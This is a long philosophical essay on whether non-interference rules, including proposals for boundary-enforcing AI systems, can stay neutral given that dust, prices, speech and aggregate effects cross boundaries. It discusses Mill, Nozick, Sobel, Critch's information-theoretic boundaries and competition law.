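# Unavoidable cross-boundary effects under non-interference rules

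## Non-interference rules and what crosses a boundary

A non-interference rule forbids one party from affecting what lies inside another's boundary without the other's consent. The parties may be people, towns or states, and the boundary may enclose a body, a farm, a territory or a mind. Philosophers have long defended such rules as a way for people with different religions and morals to live side by side. More recently, some AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have proposed that a very capable AI system should enforce such a rule.

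A non-interference rule is appealing because it lets people leave their deepest disagreements unsettled. In his blog essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, Scott Alexander (2014) took religious freedom as the model, since Catholics and Protestants can tolerate each other without first finding out which of them is right. He added that the principle everyone sticks to has to be neutral, so it cannot be the Bible, Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, or anything else that seems to let one philosophy judge the others. Whether a non-interference rule can be neutral depends on its details, which are hard to settle because smoke, prices and ideas cross every boundary and someone has to decide which of them the rule covers.

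A crossing is any effect that one party's conduct has inside another's boundary, harmful or not. The enforcer is the court, government or AI system that applies the rule. A strict rule forbids every crossing without consent, however small. None of the best-known proposals is that strict.

### Five proposals

The oldest of these rules is the harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. His own good is not a sufficient reason. Society enforces the principle through public opinion as well as the law. It would prevent attacks on people's rights, fraud, and the breach of duties such as paying one's debts. In exceptional cases, it could also punish a failure to act, such as not saving a life. Once conduct damages other people's interests, society has jurisdiction,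 but it must still ask whether interfering would serve the general welfare.

Mill accepted that private conduct can affect other people. He defined the private sphere as conduct that affects only the agent "directly, and in the first instance", and he stated his critics' strongest objection himself: "No person is an entirely isolated being." A man who ruins himself with drink also hurts those who depend on him. Mill answered that if the man fails to support his family, society may punish him for that failure but not for the drinking, just as it may punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. Mill wrote that society can bear the remaining damage, where the man breaks no specific duty and does no perceptible hurt to any particular person, for the sake of freedom. He was openly weighing one good against another, consistent with his view that utility is the final appeal on all ethical questions.

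The American philosopher Robert Nozick wanted a rule that did not rest on such weighing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he pictured a line around each individual "in moral space", which others may cross only with permission, and then asked whether they might also cross it if they paid compensation. He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. Suppose a mob will burn part of a town unless the authorities punish a man they know to be innocent. If their goal were to minimize rights violations, they would have a reason to punish him, but a side constraint forbids it. Nozick justified this by arguing that people are separate, each with only one life, so a gain to the others does not make up for the loss to the man who bears it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* calls these rights negative because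 they specify what others may not do to a person and give him no claim to their help.

The enforcer in Nozick's book is a night-watchman state, which protects people against violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. The last part of the book applies the idea to communities. Its "framework for utopia" is a world of many communities, each living by its own ideals, which people may join if the members admit them and leave if they wish. A central authority would stop one community from invading another, judge conflicts they could not settle peacefully, and enforce the individual's right to leave. Nozick admitted that this would not be simple, and he left some problems open. Someone might leave after the community had paid for his education in return for a promise to work there. Children would have to learn that other ways of life exist, though their parents might not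 want them to know about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

Alexander's essay imagines something very similar in a fantasy. A wizard reveals an unknown archipelago, groups of like-minded people found colonies there, and a common government called UniGov keeps order among them. UniGov first bans war. Then it takes on "externalities", costs that one party's activity imposes on others. If some communities emit carbon that threatens to destroy others, UniGov makes them stop, by military force if necessary. It lets each community limit the outside media that reach it. It also guarantees anyone free passage out, regulates how parents bring up children, requires every child to attend a class about the other communities, and puts extra taxes on people who use a high-tax community's schools and then move away. Stopping war is thus one of about half a dozen duties, yet Alexander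 wrote that UniGov "does very very little" and called it a perfect night-watchman state. He made exceptions for the duties about children and taxes, but didn't mention those about carbon and media, which he had given UniGov a page earlier.

The essay suggests why the list grew. Under what Alexander calls the Strict Principle of Harm, the government may act only against violence and theft. This is far more permissive than a strict rule in the sense above, which forbids every crossing. Under the Loose Principle, the government may also act against indirect harms, such as the effect of tobacco advertising. He found that almost nobody accepts the Strict Principle, because indirect harms are real. The Loose Principle brings back the old struggle to control other people, because each side can find some indirect harm in how the other lives, and the arguments never end.

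In the plan of David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, the enforcer is an AI system. In a January 2023 comment, which *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reprints, he said his favourite target for advanced AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he thought far less ambitious than teaching an AI the whole of human values. *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality* (2023) reports that one version of the plan has an AI system minimise violations of its citizens' boundaries, and that a later stage has a "night watchman Singleton", a single dominant AI that ensures only a baseline of protection. The name comes from Nozick, but the goal of minimising violations does not fit his view. An AI with that goal would have a reason to violate one person's boundary if this prevented two violations elsewhere, which a side constraint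 rules out.

Davidad hopes to define boundaries mathematically using Markov blankets, which are sets of variables through which all influence between the inside and outside of a system has to pass. In a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he explained that an act "pierces" a boundary when it makes the abstract model of that boundary predict events less well. Ordinary speech does not do this, because the model already accounts for information arriving through the senses. Destroying all of a person's food sources without touching his body almost certainly does not do it either. Davidad agreed, in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), that protecting boundaries would give much of safety but not all of it, and that someone would have to specify clean water and clean air separately. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports his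 view that the plan could stop people dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, which develops inside the boundary. The gap around clean air is a problem for a non-interference rule, because fouling a neighbour's air is a clear case of interference and davidad's definition does not reliably cover it.

Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) is the most recent and most political of the five proposals. It imagines the major powers agreeing to build one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with the narrow job of keeping the peace. The AI would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence that might act against the peace. States would still handle single murders. If a country prepared an invasion, the AI would first warn it that the attack could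 not succeed and then, if necessary, destroy its weapons without injuring people.

Neyman's list also goes beyond force. The AI would block premature claims to outer space, AI-enforced dictatorships that could become permanent, and "underhanded negotiation tactics". His example is the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. A drawing made in America physically injures nobody and takes nobody's property, and many Americans would defend the right to make it. To stop the threat, the AI would have to distinguish this extortion from ordinary bargaining, such as a threat to buy oil elsewhere. Neyman expected disputes over such details and suggested several ways to resolve them, including a panel that would work like a court.

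### Four kinds of crossing

The enforcers' lists keep growing because boundaries are causally porous, meaning that no boundary stops all effects. One reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asked how much of a toxin a person may give someone else before violating a boundary, and whether exhaling carbon dioxide is acceptable. A strict rule would forbid exhaling, along with nearly everything else people do near one another. A workable rule has to allow some effects to cross, and it helps to sort these by how they travel.

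Physical effects are the most familiar. Dust, noise, floodwater and germs bring matter or energy into the neighbour's domain. Physical risks belong in the same category. A store of explosives beside a border may never go off, but it puts the people on the other side at risk.

Market effects travel through prices. When a new shop takes customers from an old one, nothing enters the old shop and its owner keeps all his stock, but the stock is worth less.

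Cultural influence spreads through speech, images and example. Alexander gives the case of a tobacco billboard, which injures no one and takes no one's property, though more people will smoke where it hangs. Davidad named advertising as a weak point of his own boundary concept.

Aggregate effects come from many contributions, each of which may be negligible alone. Carbon from millions of chimneys warms the climate, though nobody could detect the effect of a single chimney. Aggregate effects are distinguished by their number of sources and can travel by air, by price or by speech. An enforcer who examines one act at a time may find nothing to forbid.

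People tend to judge a cross-boundary effect by how it travels. Most accept some control of smoke, few would ban a cheaper import, and opinion divides over foreign broadcasts. These judgments don't match the size of the damage. A factory that loses its market may be worse off than a farmer with dust on his fields, so a rule that covers dust but ignores prices needs a justification other than the size of the loss.

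### Ridge and Vale

An invented case illustrates three of these crossings together. Ridge and Vale are neighbouring communities that have agreed to a non-interference rule but have not yet written its details. Ridge opens a kiln upwind of Vale's orchards, and its dust settles on the trees. Vale would have harvested 1,050 tonnes of fruit this year without the dust. It harvested 1,010 tonnes, which is 40 fewer than that but 10 more than last year's 1,000. Fruit sells for 1,000 crowns a tonne, so the missing 40 tonnes are worth 40,000 crowns. The kiln earns Ridge 60,000 crowns a year.

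Ridge's cheap tiles also undercut Vale's tile-maker, and Ridge's broadcasts reach Vale's young people. Vale has consented to none of this. Neither community disputes the figures. There is no aggregate effect while Ridge has the only kiln, but there would be one if many communities built small kilns whose dust did damage only in combination.

The five enforcers would disagree about the dust alone. For Mill, the lost fruit is definite damage to particular people, so society may step in, but it need not close the kiln. For Nozick, the answer depends on whether Vale's rights include a right against dust, and he conceded that his book offers no precise theory of what rights are based on. UniGov acts against pollution that threatens to destroy a community, and Alexander gave no figure for lesser damage. Davidad's AI would probably have to consult whatever its designers had written about clean air.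 Neyman's AI would leave the matter to Ridge and Vale.

### A test of neutrality

Whoever drafts the rule for Ridge and Vale has to decide, among other things, which channels count, what to compare this year's harvest with, and how much dust is too little to matter. For each choice, we can ask whether it can be settled by a fact, by a procedure that all parties accept, or only by a substantive value judgment.

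Measurement can establish whether dust reached the orchards and how much fruit was lost to it. The experts' figure of 1,050 tonnes might be wrong, but better measurement would correct it without either community having to change its mind about what is worth having. Measurement can settle a dispute this way only once the communities agree on which effects matter, because it cannot show that dust should count and broadcasts should not.

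A vote, a lottery or an arbitrator's ruling can settle a disputed choice if every party, including the eventual loser, accepts the procedure. If one party, Vale, never accepted the arbitrator, anyone who imposes the ruling anyway needs some other justification.

A substantive value judgment is a judgment about which interests or ways of life matter, and how much, that some affected parties could reject. Examples are the judgments that orchards deserve more protection than kilns and that Vale's young people are better off for hearing Ridge's broadcasts. Deciding where the boundary itself lies may also require such a judgment. The reader who asked about carbon dioxide in the breath pointed out, in the same comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, that one might expect a single intuitive boundary around a human being, but that property and communities have several possible boundaries,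 and culture and local law currently determine which applies.

A rule that needs such judgments may still be a good rule. Mill never claimed to do without them, and Nozick doubted that any set of principles is obvious, precise and complete enough to make politics unnecessary. But Alexander wanted to claim that such a rule does not let one philosophy judge the others, and each judgment the enforcer has to make weakens that claim.

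## Why a ban on every crossing forbids almost everything

An enforcer would have less to judge under a strict rule than under any other version. It would not have to choose between smoke and broadcasts, or decide how much dust is too little to matter. It would only have to find out whether something crossed the boundary and whether the person inside had agreed to it. Those are mostly questions of fact, so the strict rule looks very good on the test of neutrality.

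A ban on every crossing also forbids almost everything. A man who turns on a lamp in his own house sends light onto his neighbour's land. The economist David Friedman extended this point to single photons and single molecules of carbon dioxide, and the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, a libertarian column, points out that the same difficulty applies to people's bodies. Allowing crossings with consent doesn't solve the problem, because everyone the light might reach would have to agree first. The reply that neighbours tacitly consent to each other's lamps faces Nozick's objection that tacit consent is "not worth the paper it is not written on".

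### No lower limit

Philosophers press this paralysis objection hardest against theories of self-ownership. (The Paralysis Argument is a different objection, about the distant consequences of ordinary acts.) John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that every man has a property in his own person. In the modern version, a person has the same rights over his body that an owner has over a thing, so a surgeon may not take his kidney without his consent, even if he doesn't need it and it would save someone else's life.

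Nozick, who worked in this tradition, admitted that it sets no minimum for harm. It holds, he wrote, that "stealing a penny or a pin or anything from someone violates his rights". Sobel, in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, calls this commitment No Lower Limit and agrees with Nozick that it causes trouble when an act only risks harm. Nozick considered a rule on which a risky act violates someone's rights only if its expected harm, the size of the harm times its probability, exceeds a fixed value. He could not see how his tradition could set that value. Suppose a crown has a hundred pennies and someone runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of smashing your ten-crown pot. Your expected loss is a penny. If stealing a penny from you violates your rights, it is hard to explain why imposing this risk does not.

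Nozick recognized that every system of criminal justice will sometimes punish an innocent person, so a ban on all such risks would rule out punishment and prevent his own night-watchman state from doing its job. He wrote that a society which banned every risky act would "ill fit a picture of a free society". He proposed allowing people to cross someone's boundary if they compensated that person.

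Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that Lockean rights are too restrictive about pollution and may be too permissive about risk. Taking property boundaries seriously would mean opposing what he called "laissez polluer" and restricting much of the freedom that Lockeans want to protect, even though people associate their theories with laissez-faire. But if only actual damage counts as a crossing, storing explosives beside the border wrongs nobody as long as they never go off. Railton thought this should especially trouble anyone who believes that Lockean rights express respect for persons. He blamed the underlying picture of individuals as free inside property-like boundaries and absolutely constrained by them, which doesn't fit people who are connected through a shared environment.

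One of Railton's examples is a gardener who sprays lettuce with insecticide. The spray drifts next door, and the neighbour breathes it and develops a nervous disorder. Railton said that, on a Lockean view, the gardener has wrongfully crossed a boundary even if he could not have foreseen the result. Badhwar rejects this reading in *Are Self-Ownership Rights Paralyzing?*, arguing that a rights violation requires intention, foreseeability or negligence. She says there is no such thing as unintended theft, and that if the wind blows her into someone's house, she has not invaded it. The victim may still defend himself, as he may against a tornado, and the law may still make the gardener pay, but neither shows that the gardener violated a right.

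Badhwar is probably right about accidents that nobody could foresee. But as Sobel points out, excusing them barely loosens the strict rule, because the paralysis comes from effects that people foresee. Drivers know that exhaust drifts, and Ridge knows that its dust lands on Vale's trees.

### Sobel's dilemma

Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, invented a pollutant to isolate the problem. People produce it when they drive cars, fly planes, mow lawns and make toasters. Its only effect is to make people itch once a year, in proportion to how much has landed on their skin. Even the worst itch is only annoying. Still, a person's skin belongs to him if anything does, and others irritate it without his permission.

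An infringement does what a right protects against, and a violation is an infringement that nothing justifies. With that distinction in hand, the argument has four steps:

1. Causing the itch infringes a right, however mild the itch is.
2. Either every infringement takes the same amount of social good to justify, or a smaller one takes less.
3. If every infringement takes the same amount, each itch is as hard to justify as the theft of a kidney. One car journey may cause thousands of itches, so the rule forbids driving, most industry and perhaps most uses of fire.
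4. If a smaller infringement takes less, someone has to work out how much each infringement matters.

Sobel calls the first alternative in step 2 All Infringements are Equal. Few people will want to accept its implications, though some have come close. The libertarian Murray Rothbard wrote in 1970 that the remedy for air pollution was simply to stop anyone from injecting pollutants into the air, though he later asked for proof of harm. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne, who described himself to Sobel as a reluctant absolutist, holds that it would be unjust to injure one person slightly to save millions of lives. Nozick left open whether rights might give way to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". That exception would not permit the toaster factory, because it still sets the same very high threshold for every infringement.

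The fourth step takes away much of what made self-ownership attractive. Defenders of self-ownership could say that the state may not take a man's blood or money because they are his, without asking whether he would miss them. Sobel notes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, had to weigh each interference in this way, and that doing so made their defence of liberty look insecure.

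Several philosophers have tried to avoid both alternatives. Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka describe a person who, while putting out a dangerous fire, accidentally sends a small bit of stone a hundred yards, where it lightly flicks someone's hand. They concede that full self-ownership makes this a violation. They then list four possible exceptions: the crossing was very improbable, the harm was trivial, nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, or the benefits to others are enormous. A theory may adopt any combination of these, which makes sixteen versions of the rule, and most of them also need a numerical threshold for "very improbable" or "trivial". The drafters for Ridge and Vale would therefore have more choices to make than before. Sobel objects that the list is ad hoc.

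Otsuka has also suggested that self-ownership protects people only against others who intentionally use them as a means. This would permit the itch, but it would also permit someone to blast rock to clear his land, knowing that the explosion will kill the people next door, because he is not using them as a means.

Most defenders of self-ownership can't treat custom as the authority on what counts as an infringement, because people customarily accept some redistributive taxation, which most of these defenders regard as a serious infringement. This is a problem even though an enforcer could look up what people ordinarily think, and people don't ordinarily think a little exhaust infringes anybody's property. Another problem is that Ridge and Vale may have different customs about dust.

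Sobel recommends that the justification an infringement needs should vary with the harm and the risk. For example, he suggests that an infringement which does N units of harm might need 20N units of social good to justify it. This explains why you may borrow someone's tennis racket without asking if you need it to save a life, but may not take their kidney for the same purpose. It can also explain why flying a well-maintained plane over someone's head seems fine while playing Russian roulette on them with a great many chambers does not, even if the chance of death is the same, because the flight does some good. This is still a theory of rights, since it doesn't allow harming one person merely because others gain slightly more than that person loses.

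The theory also weighs interests, and its verdict depends on how heavily it weighs harm. Suppose the 40,000 crowns of lost fruit are the whole harm of Ridge's kiln, its 60,000 crowns of earnings are the whole benefit, and a crown matters equally in both places. With a multiplier of 1, Ridge may fire the kiln. With any multiplier above 1.5 it may not, and with Sobel's 20 the kiln would have to earn 800,000 crowns. The drafters cannot find the right multiplier by measuring dust or fruit. Sobel concedes that there may be no single number that fits all our intuitions, and suggests that intended harm might need a larger one.

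The drafters also have to say what counts as a large harm. An objective scale would let the enforcer decide which infringements are serious, regardless of what the owner thinks. Sobel finds this absurd as an account of ownership. If Joe owns something and would much rather we infringed on it in way A than in way B, it would be odd to choose B out of respect for his ownership.

A subjective scale measures the seriousness of an infringement by how much the owner minds it. A person who does not much mind others telling him what to eat or whom to sleep with would then have only weak protection against it, even though he never agreed to it. Sobel concludes that the familiar liberties would once again depend on how people happen to feel. The scale looks more neutral because how much Vale minds the dust is a fact about Vale, but the enforcer would still have to compare Vale's dislike with Ridge's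 gain. And if Vale hated Ridge's broadcasts more than it hated losing fruit to the dust, the scale would protect it more strongly against talk than against dust.

A libertarian can accept this conclusion. In *Libertarianism and pollution*, published by the IEA, a British free-market institute, the libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues that any successful solution to the pollution problem would push libertarians away from the absolutism of Ayn Rand, Rothbard and Nozick and towards the more moderate liberalism of Adam Smith, David Hume and Friedrich Hayek. That may well be an improvement, but it would mean giving up the idea that an enforcer can protect boundaries without judging what the things inside them are worth.

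### Measuring a crossing in bits

Ordinary words such as "property" and "harm" may be causing the trouble, and a mathematical definition may do better. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) supplies the mathematics that davidad's plan draws on. Critch wants to define a living system's boundary using only information and causation, without reference to anyone's particular preferences. He speculates that creatures with very different goals could then agree to respect boundaries, because all of them could check where the boundaries are.

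He divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts. For a human being, the viscera are everything inside. The active boundary consists of the features that the inside mainly controls, which we can think of as actions. The passive boundary consists of the features that the surroundings mainly control, which we can think of as perceptions. The environment is everything else. Critch then defines infiltration, the amount of information that gets in without passing through perception:

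Infiltration = Aggₜ I((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

- V, A, P and E are the states of the viscera, the active boundary, the passive boundary and the environment.
- The subscripts t and t+1 mark one moment and the next.
- I(X; Y | Z) is the conditional mutual information, which is the number of bits that learning Y tells you about X when you already know Z.
- Agg combines the values for all moments into one number, for instance by taking the average or the maximum.

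Suppose an observer knows everything about a woman's body at this moment, including everything she perceives. Infiltration is how much better the observer could predict her next internal state and action by also seeing her surroundings. The calculation assumes a probability distribution over possible histories of the world. Exfiltration is the parallel measure for information that leaks out, and the boundary is perfect if both are zero.

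Critch calls real boundaries approximate. Treating the woman as someone who decides what to do based on her own state and perceptions ignores the direct influences that her surroundings always have on her insides. Heat and radiation, for example, reach her organs whether or not she perceives them. A strict rule requiring zero infiltration would again forbid almost everything, so the drafters would have to allow a certain number of bits of infiltration.

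Bits, however, do not track harm. In an invented example, which is not Critch's, a harmless tracer enters a sleeping woman's blood if a fair coin lands heads. Separately, a machine in her room has a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing a poison that always kills. Assume that both bypass the senses and every other part of the passive boundary, and that nothing about her present state predicts either event. When the environment settles whether something with probability p happens inside her, the information is

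H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For the tracer p is 1/2, which gives exactly 1 bit. For the poison p is 1/1000, which gives about 0.011 bits. The harmless tracer scores nearly ninety times as high as the poison, so any limit low enough to stop the poison would stop the tracer too. If the chance of release rose to one in two, the poison would also score 1 bit. Above that its score would fall, and a machine that was certain to kill her would score zero, because people learn nothing from an event that was bound to happen.

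However, Critch offers infiltration as a test of whether a boundary exists and how well it holds, and he separates crossing a boundary from violating it. He imagines two single-celled creatures, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's way of making decisions intact and Bailey decides to open up, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. This distinction handles the invented example much better, because the poison ends the woman's decision-making and the tracer doesn't affect it.

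To apply the idea, though, an enforcer must measure how badly a crossing has damaged someone's decision-making. Critch gives two examples of an error measure and says the exact choice doesn't matter for his purposes. The first is how surprised someone would be, on average, by the system's real behaviour if they predicted it from a decision rule. Over a single step, the smallest error any decision rule can achieve on this measure equals the infiltration, so the poison again scores 0.011 bits. The second uses a distance between states of the system, so someone would have to decide how far a dead woman is from a healthy one and how far an itching woman is from a comfortable one. Such a scale could track harm, but only because its designer had built a judgment about harm into it.

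Deciding what belongs to the passive boundary is also difficult. Sobel's pollutant lands on the skin. If the skin's surface is part of the passive boundary, the pollutant counts as something perceived and the itch adds no infiltration. The same might be true of a slow poison absorbed through the skin. Scott Garrabrant, commenting on Critch's post, doubted that the boundary divides neatly into active and passive features, because the inside and the outside may both control some features, and neither may control others. Critch suggested dividing the credit with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. That might settle how to classify the skin, but it would not show that whatever comes through it is harmless.

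A ban on every crossing also forbids the ones people consent to. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the scalpel, and the patient could do nothing about it. Davidad thinks Critch's broader idea of "boundary protocols", ways for people to open their boundaries to each other, would solve this if it worked, but he could not yet see how to fill in the mathematics.

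In the same discussion, the reader who asked about the carbon dioxide in a person's breath then asked about a little ethanol, and then a lot. The reader found it hard to think of one heuristic that would cover all these cases, but allowed that a cleverer person might. Infiltration isn't that heuristic, because one glass of wine and ten glasses enter the body by the same route, and the difference that matters is their effect on the drinker.

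### Elbow room

Eric Mack, a libertarian philosopher, thinks the paralysis objection mistakes what rights are for. In his view, they exist so that people can live their own lives, so their limits must leave everyone "elbow room" to use them. As Badhwar reports his argument, negligible intrusions that people cannot avoid while exercising their own rights are at worst annoyances, not boundary crossings. Mack takes this distinction from the English case *Bamford v Turnley*. The same act becomes wrong if someone does it out of malice. Badhwar also cites Jason Brennan and Bas van der Vossen, who remark that nobody ever meant self-ownership to protect people from specks of dust or the gravitational pull of passers-by.

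Badhwar distinguishes liberty rights, which are rights to act, from claim rights, which require others to keep out, and argues that claim rights exist to protect liberty rights. If every sound, smell and ray of light that reaches a stranger infringes the stranger's claim rights, nobody can exercise any liberty right without infringing somebody's rights. But a right that no one has any right to exercise is not a right, so the claim rights have been drawn in the wrong place. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka call full self-ownership too demanding. Badhwar objects even to this description because it suggests that better people could live up to full self-ownership, when nobody could.

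This is a good argument against the strict rule, but it establishes only that some crossings must be allowed, not which ones. Both communities would have rights they could use under a rule that allowed breathing and banned every kiln, or under one that allowed the kiln and left Vale to grow what it could under the dust.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defined full self-ownership as the fullest right a person can have over herself provided that everyone else has the same right. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka apply a version of this formula and conclude that a flick from a bit of stone violates full self-ownership. Badhwar applies the same formula and concludes that full self-ownership must permit minor, unintended and unavoidable intrusions. They can disagree because widening either what the owner may keep out or what the owner may do makes the right fuller. Beyond a certain point, widening one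 narrows the other, and the formula alone does not determine how much of one to give up for the other.

Part of this trade can be made without ranking anyone's liberties. Everyone exhales, everyone is exposed to other people's breath, and nobody could live under a ban on exhaling. Catholics and Protestants can agree to permit exhaling, and so can Ridge and Vale. The same goes for body heat. These permissions rest on a fact about human bodies, and it is hard to imagine a way of life that could reject them. But there are very few of them. The same argument doesn't cover cars, toasters or kilns, since people have lived without cars and toasters, and Vale lives without a kiln.

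Two rules can also be compared without a ranking when one gives everybody at least as much freedom and at least as much protection as the other, and gives somebody more of either. By this test, a ban on whistling indoors where no one else can hear is worse than no ban, because it restricts the whistler and protects nobody. But letting Ridge fire the kiln gives Ridge more freedom and leaves Vale without clean orchards, so neither permitting the firing nor banning it is better for both.

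The drafters could count each community's options, but the totals would depend on how finely the options were described. A ban on the kiln could remove one option from Ridge, firing the kiln, or several hundred, one for each shape of tile. Permitting the kiln could deprive Vale of forty tonnes of fruit, one way of growing it, or a whole tradition of orchard-keeping. Weighting the options by importance would stop the totals from changing with the description, but the weights would be the ranking of liberties that the drafters wanted to avoid.

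Nicola Mulkeen, whose article "Rescuing Self-Ownership" the Mises Institute column praises, accepts that self-ownership may have to make room for liberties. Mulkeen adds that these liberties must be equal, because otherwise one person's use of them could leave no room for another's. Requiring equality helps a little, since it would rule out an arrangement that favoured only Ridge. But suppose each community may send a tonne of dust a year across the border. Ridge will use its allowance, while Vale, which has no kiln, will gain nothing from its own. Suppose instead that each may pursue its main livelihood. Then the kiln and the orchards are both protected, and equality does not determine which has to give way. Mulkeen relies on a list of basic liberties, drawn mostly from the philosophers John Rawls and H. L. A. Hart. A list gives the enforcer something to equalise, but a community that prized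 something not on it could reasonably complain.

One commenter on Critch's post argues that it makes little sense to fix people's boundaries in advance and then ask how they should cooperate. Two people locked in a tiny closet, for example, cannot keep any personal space. The commenter would instead ask which boundaries work well "given our situation and our goal". This suits two people who both want to get out of the closet, but Ridge wants to sell tiles and Vale wants to sell fruit, so they have no shared goal.

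Flanigan (2020), in *Boundary Problems and Self-Ownership*, argues that a theory of rights does not need to make each of its ideas precise. Critics object that self-ownership depends on vague ideas such as acceptable risk, and that every attempt to make them precise either lets people endanger bystanders for no reason or forbids them to pollute at all. Flanigan replies that even if the theory did need to be precise, some wrong answers in particular cases would not destroy the reasons for believing it. She compares moral principles to laws, which can guide conduct even though they leave some cases undecided.

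This seems a reasonable defence of the theory. We know that a kidney belongs to the person it is in, even if we aren't sure about a shed skin cell. But Ridge's kiln is one of the undecided cases, and the enforcer has to let it run or shut it down. Flanigan suggests a second-order norm for such cases: people should not impose risks when they are reasonably uncertain whether they may. If uncertainty always counted against the person who acts, the enforcer would decide in Vale's favour before anyone had compared the orchards with the kiln, and much of the paralysis would return. Flanigan also admits that "reasonably uncertain" may itself be vague, and that she is not sure how to stop the regress.

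## Deciding whether market competition counts

A rule that permits some crossings has to list them, and competition is one of the exemptions people most often want. Ridge and Vale need to decide about it at once. Vale's tile-maker used to sell 20,000 tiles a year at 10 crowns each. Ridge now offers tiles at 8 crowns, so he matches that price to keep his customers, and his income falls by 40,000 crowns. The dust costs the orchards the same sum, yet most people would take the complaint about the dust seriously and tell the tile-maker to make tiles more cheaply. The drafters need a reason for treating the two losses differently.

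### The general interest

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment and wasted effort. He wrote that society gives the losers no legal or moral right to be spared this suffering, and steps in only against fraud, treachery and force, because it is "by common admission, better for the general interest of mankind" that such losses should not deter people from pursuing their goals.

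Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, took this passage to exempt competition from the harm principle. Saunders (2024), in *J.S. Mill and market harms*, replied that Mill made no such exemption. Under the principle, harm is necessary to justify coercion but not sufficient, and the tile-maker's loss is a harm like any other. Mill called trade a social act, which puts it within society's jurisdiction, and he said the case for free trade rests on different grounds from the principle of liberty. He even argued that the law could regulate procreation, because more workers could lower wages. As Saunders reads him, Mill favoured competition because it keeps prices low and because monopoly is worse, and he wanted society to insure all its members against extreme want.

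Saunders seems to be right, and this matters to the drafters. On Mill's account, the enforcer weighs the tile-maker's loss rather than ignoring it, and usually allows it, on the assumption that cheap goods and keen producers are worth what the losers suffer. Mill could expect his readers to grant this by "common admission", but a community that fixes prices so that every craftsman can live by his craft does not accept it.

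### Schoolmasters, ducks and steamships

English judges were refusing to compensate people who lost business to competitors centuries before Mill. In 1410, two masters of a grammar school in Gloucester sued a man who had opened another school in the town. According to the case record published by Boston University School of Law, their quarterly fee for each child had fallen from 40 or 24 pence to 12. They lost, and Justice Hankford said that there can be *damnum absque injuria*, damage without a legal wrong. If my neighbour builds a watermill and mine earns less, I have no claim against him, but if he disturbs the water running to my mill, I do. Ridge's tiles are like the rival mill, and its dust is like the disturbed water.

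Hankford's comparison matches what most people think, but it doesn't explain why the two cases differ. His colleagues had other reasons for rejecting the claim. Justice Hill said that the masters had no estate, or property right, in their posts. Chief Justice Thirning thought that teaching children was a spiritual matter, which his court could not try. The masters' lawyer pointed out that the owner of a market could sue someone who set up a rival market to its damage. Medieval law let people own this kind of protection from competition, and the schoolmasters' claim failed partly because nobody had granted them any. If Vale's law gave the tile-maker a monopoly, he could say that Ridge was infringing it.

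Hill also thought that a man as learned as the plaintiffs who came to teach children was doing something virtuous and charitable that benefited the people. This is close to saying that the newcomer deserved his pupils because he offered something good. Vale might say the same about cheap tiles, or it might think that the man who had roofed the town for thirty years deserved its business.

Three centuries later, in *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, a man who lured wild ducks to his decoy pond to catch them sued another who had fired guns to frighten them away. Chief Justice Holt decided for the pond's owner, even though the defendant had stood on his own ground and the ducks belonged to nobody. Holt said that anyone may open a school and draw pupils away from an existing one, but he must not shoot at the pupils to scare them off. Holt distinguished the two cases by the means the rival used, regardless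 of how many ducks the owner had lost.

In *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co* (1891), the House of Lords considered a group of shipowners that gave rebates to customers who used only its ships. When a rival company, Mogul, sent ships to collect cargo, the group sent more ships and underbid it. The Lords held that Mogul could not sue, because the group had used lawful means to protect its own trade. The Privy Council restated the principle in *Attorney-General of the Commonwealth v. Adelaide Steamship Co. Ltd* (1913). Nobody may interfere with another person's trade without just cause, but pursuing one's own trade in good faith, and solely for one's own interests, can be just cause.

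Lord Justice Fry, who heard *Mogul* in the Court of Appeal, thought that no court could draw a line between fair and unfair competition. British law now tries to draw one, and the shipowners' agreement would break the Competition Act 1998. A drafter who exempts "competition" therefore still has to decide how far traders may go in competing. The principle also assumes that seeking a profit is a good enough reason for ruining a rival's business, although Hankford would not have accepted profit as a reason for stopping his water. A community that rejects markets could reasonably ask why profit excuses the first harm but not the second.

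### Owning tiles but not their price

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave an answer based on ownership. In a passage Endörfer quotes, she imagines that you have a cupboard full of handmade lace ready for tomorrow's market. This afternoon I invent a machine that cheaply makes lace only an expert can tell from yours. Your lace will now sell for less, but I haven't damaged, dirtied or touched it, and Thomson thought it plain that I have infringed no right of yours. Similarly, Vale's tile-maker owns his tiles but not what other people are willing to pay for them.

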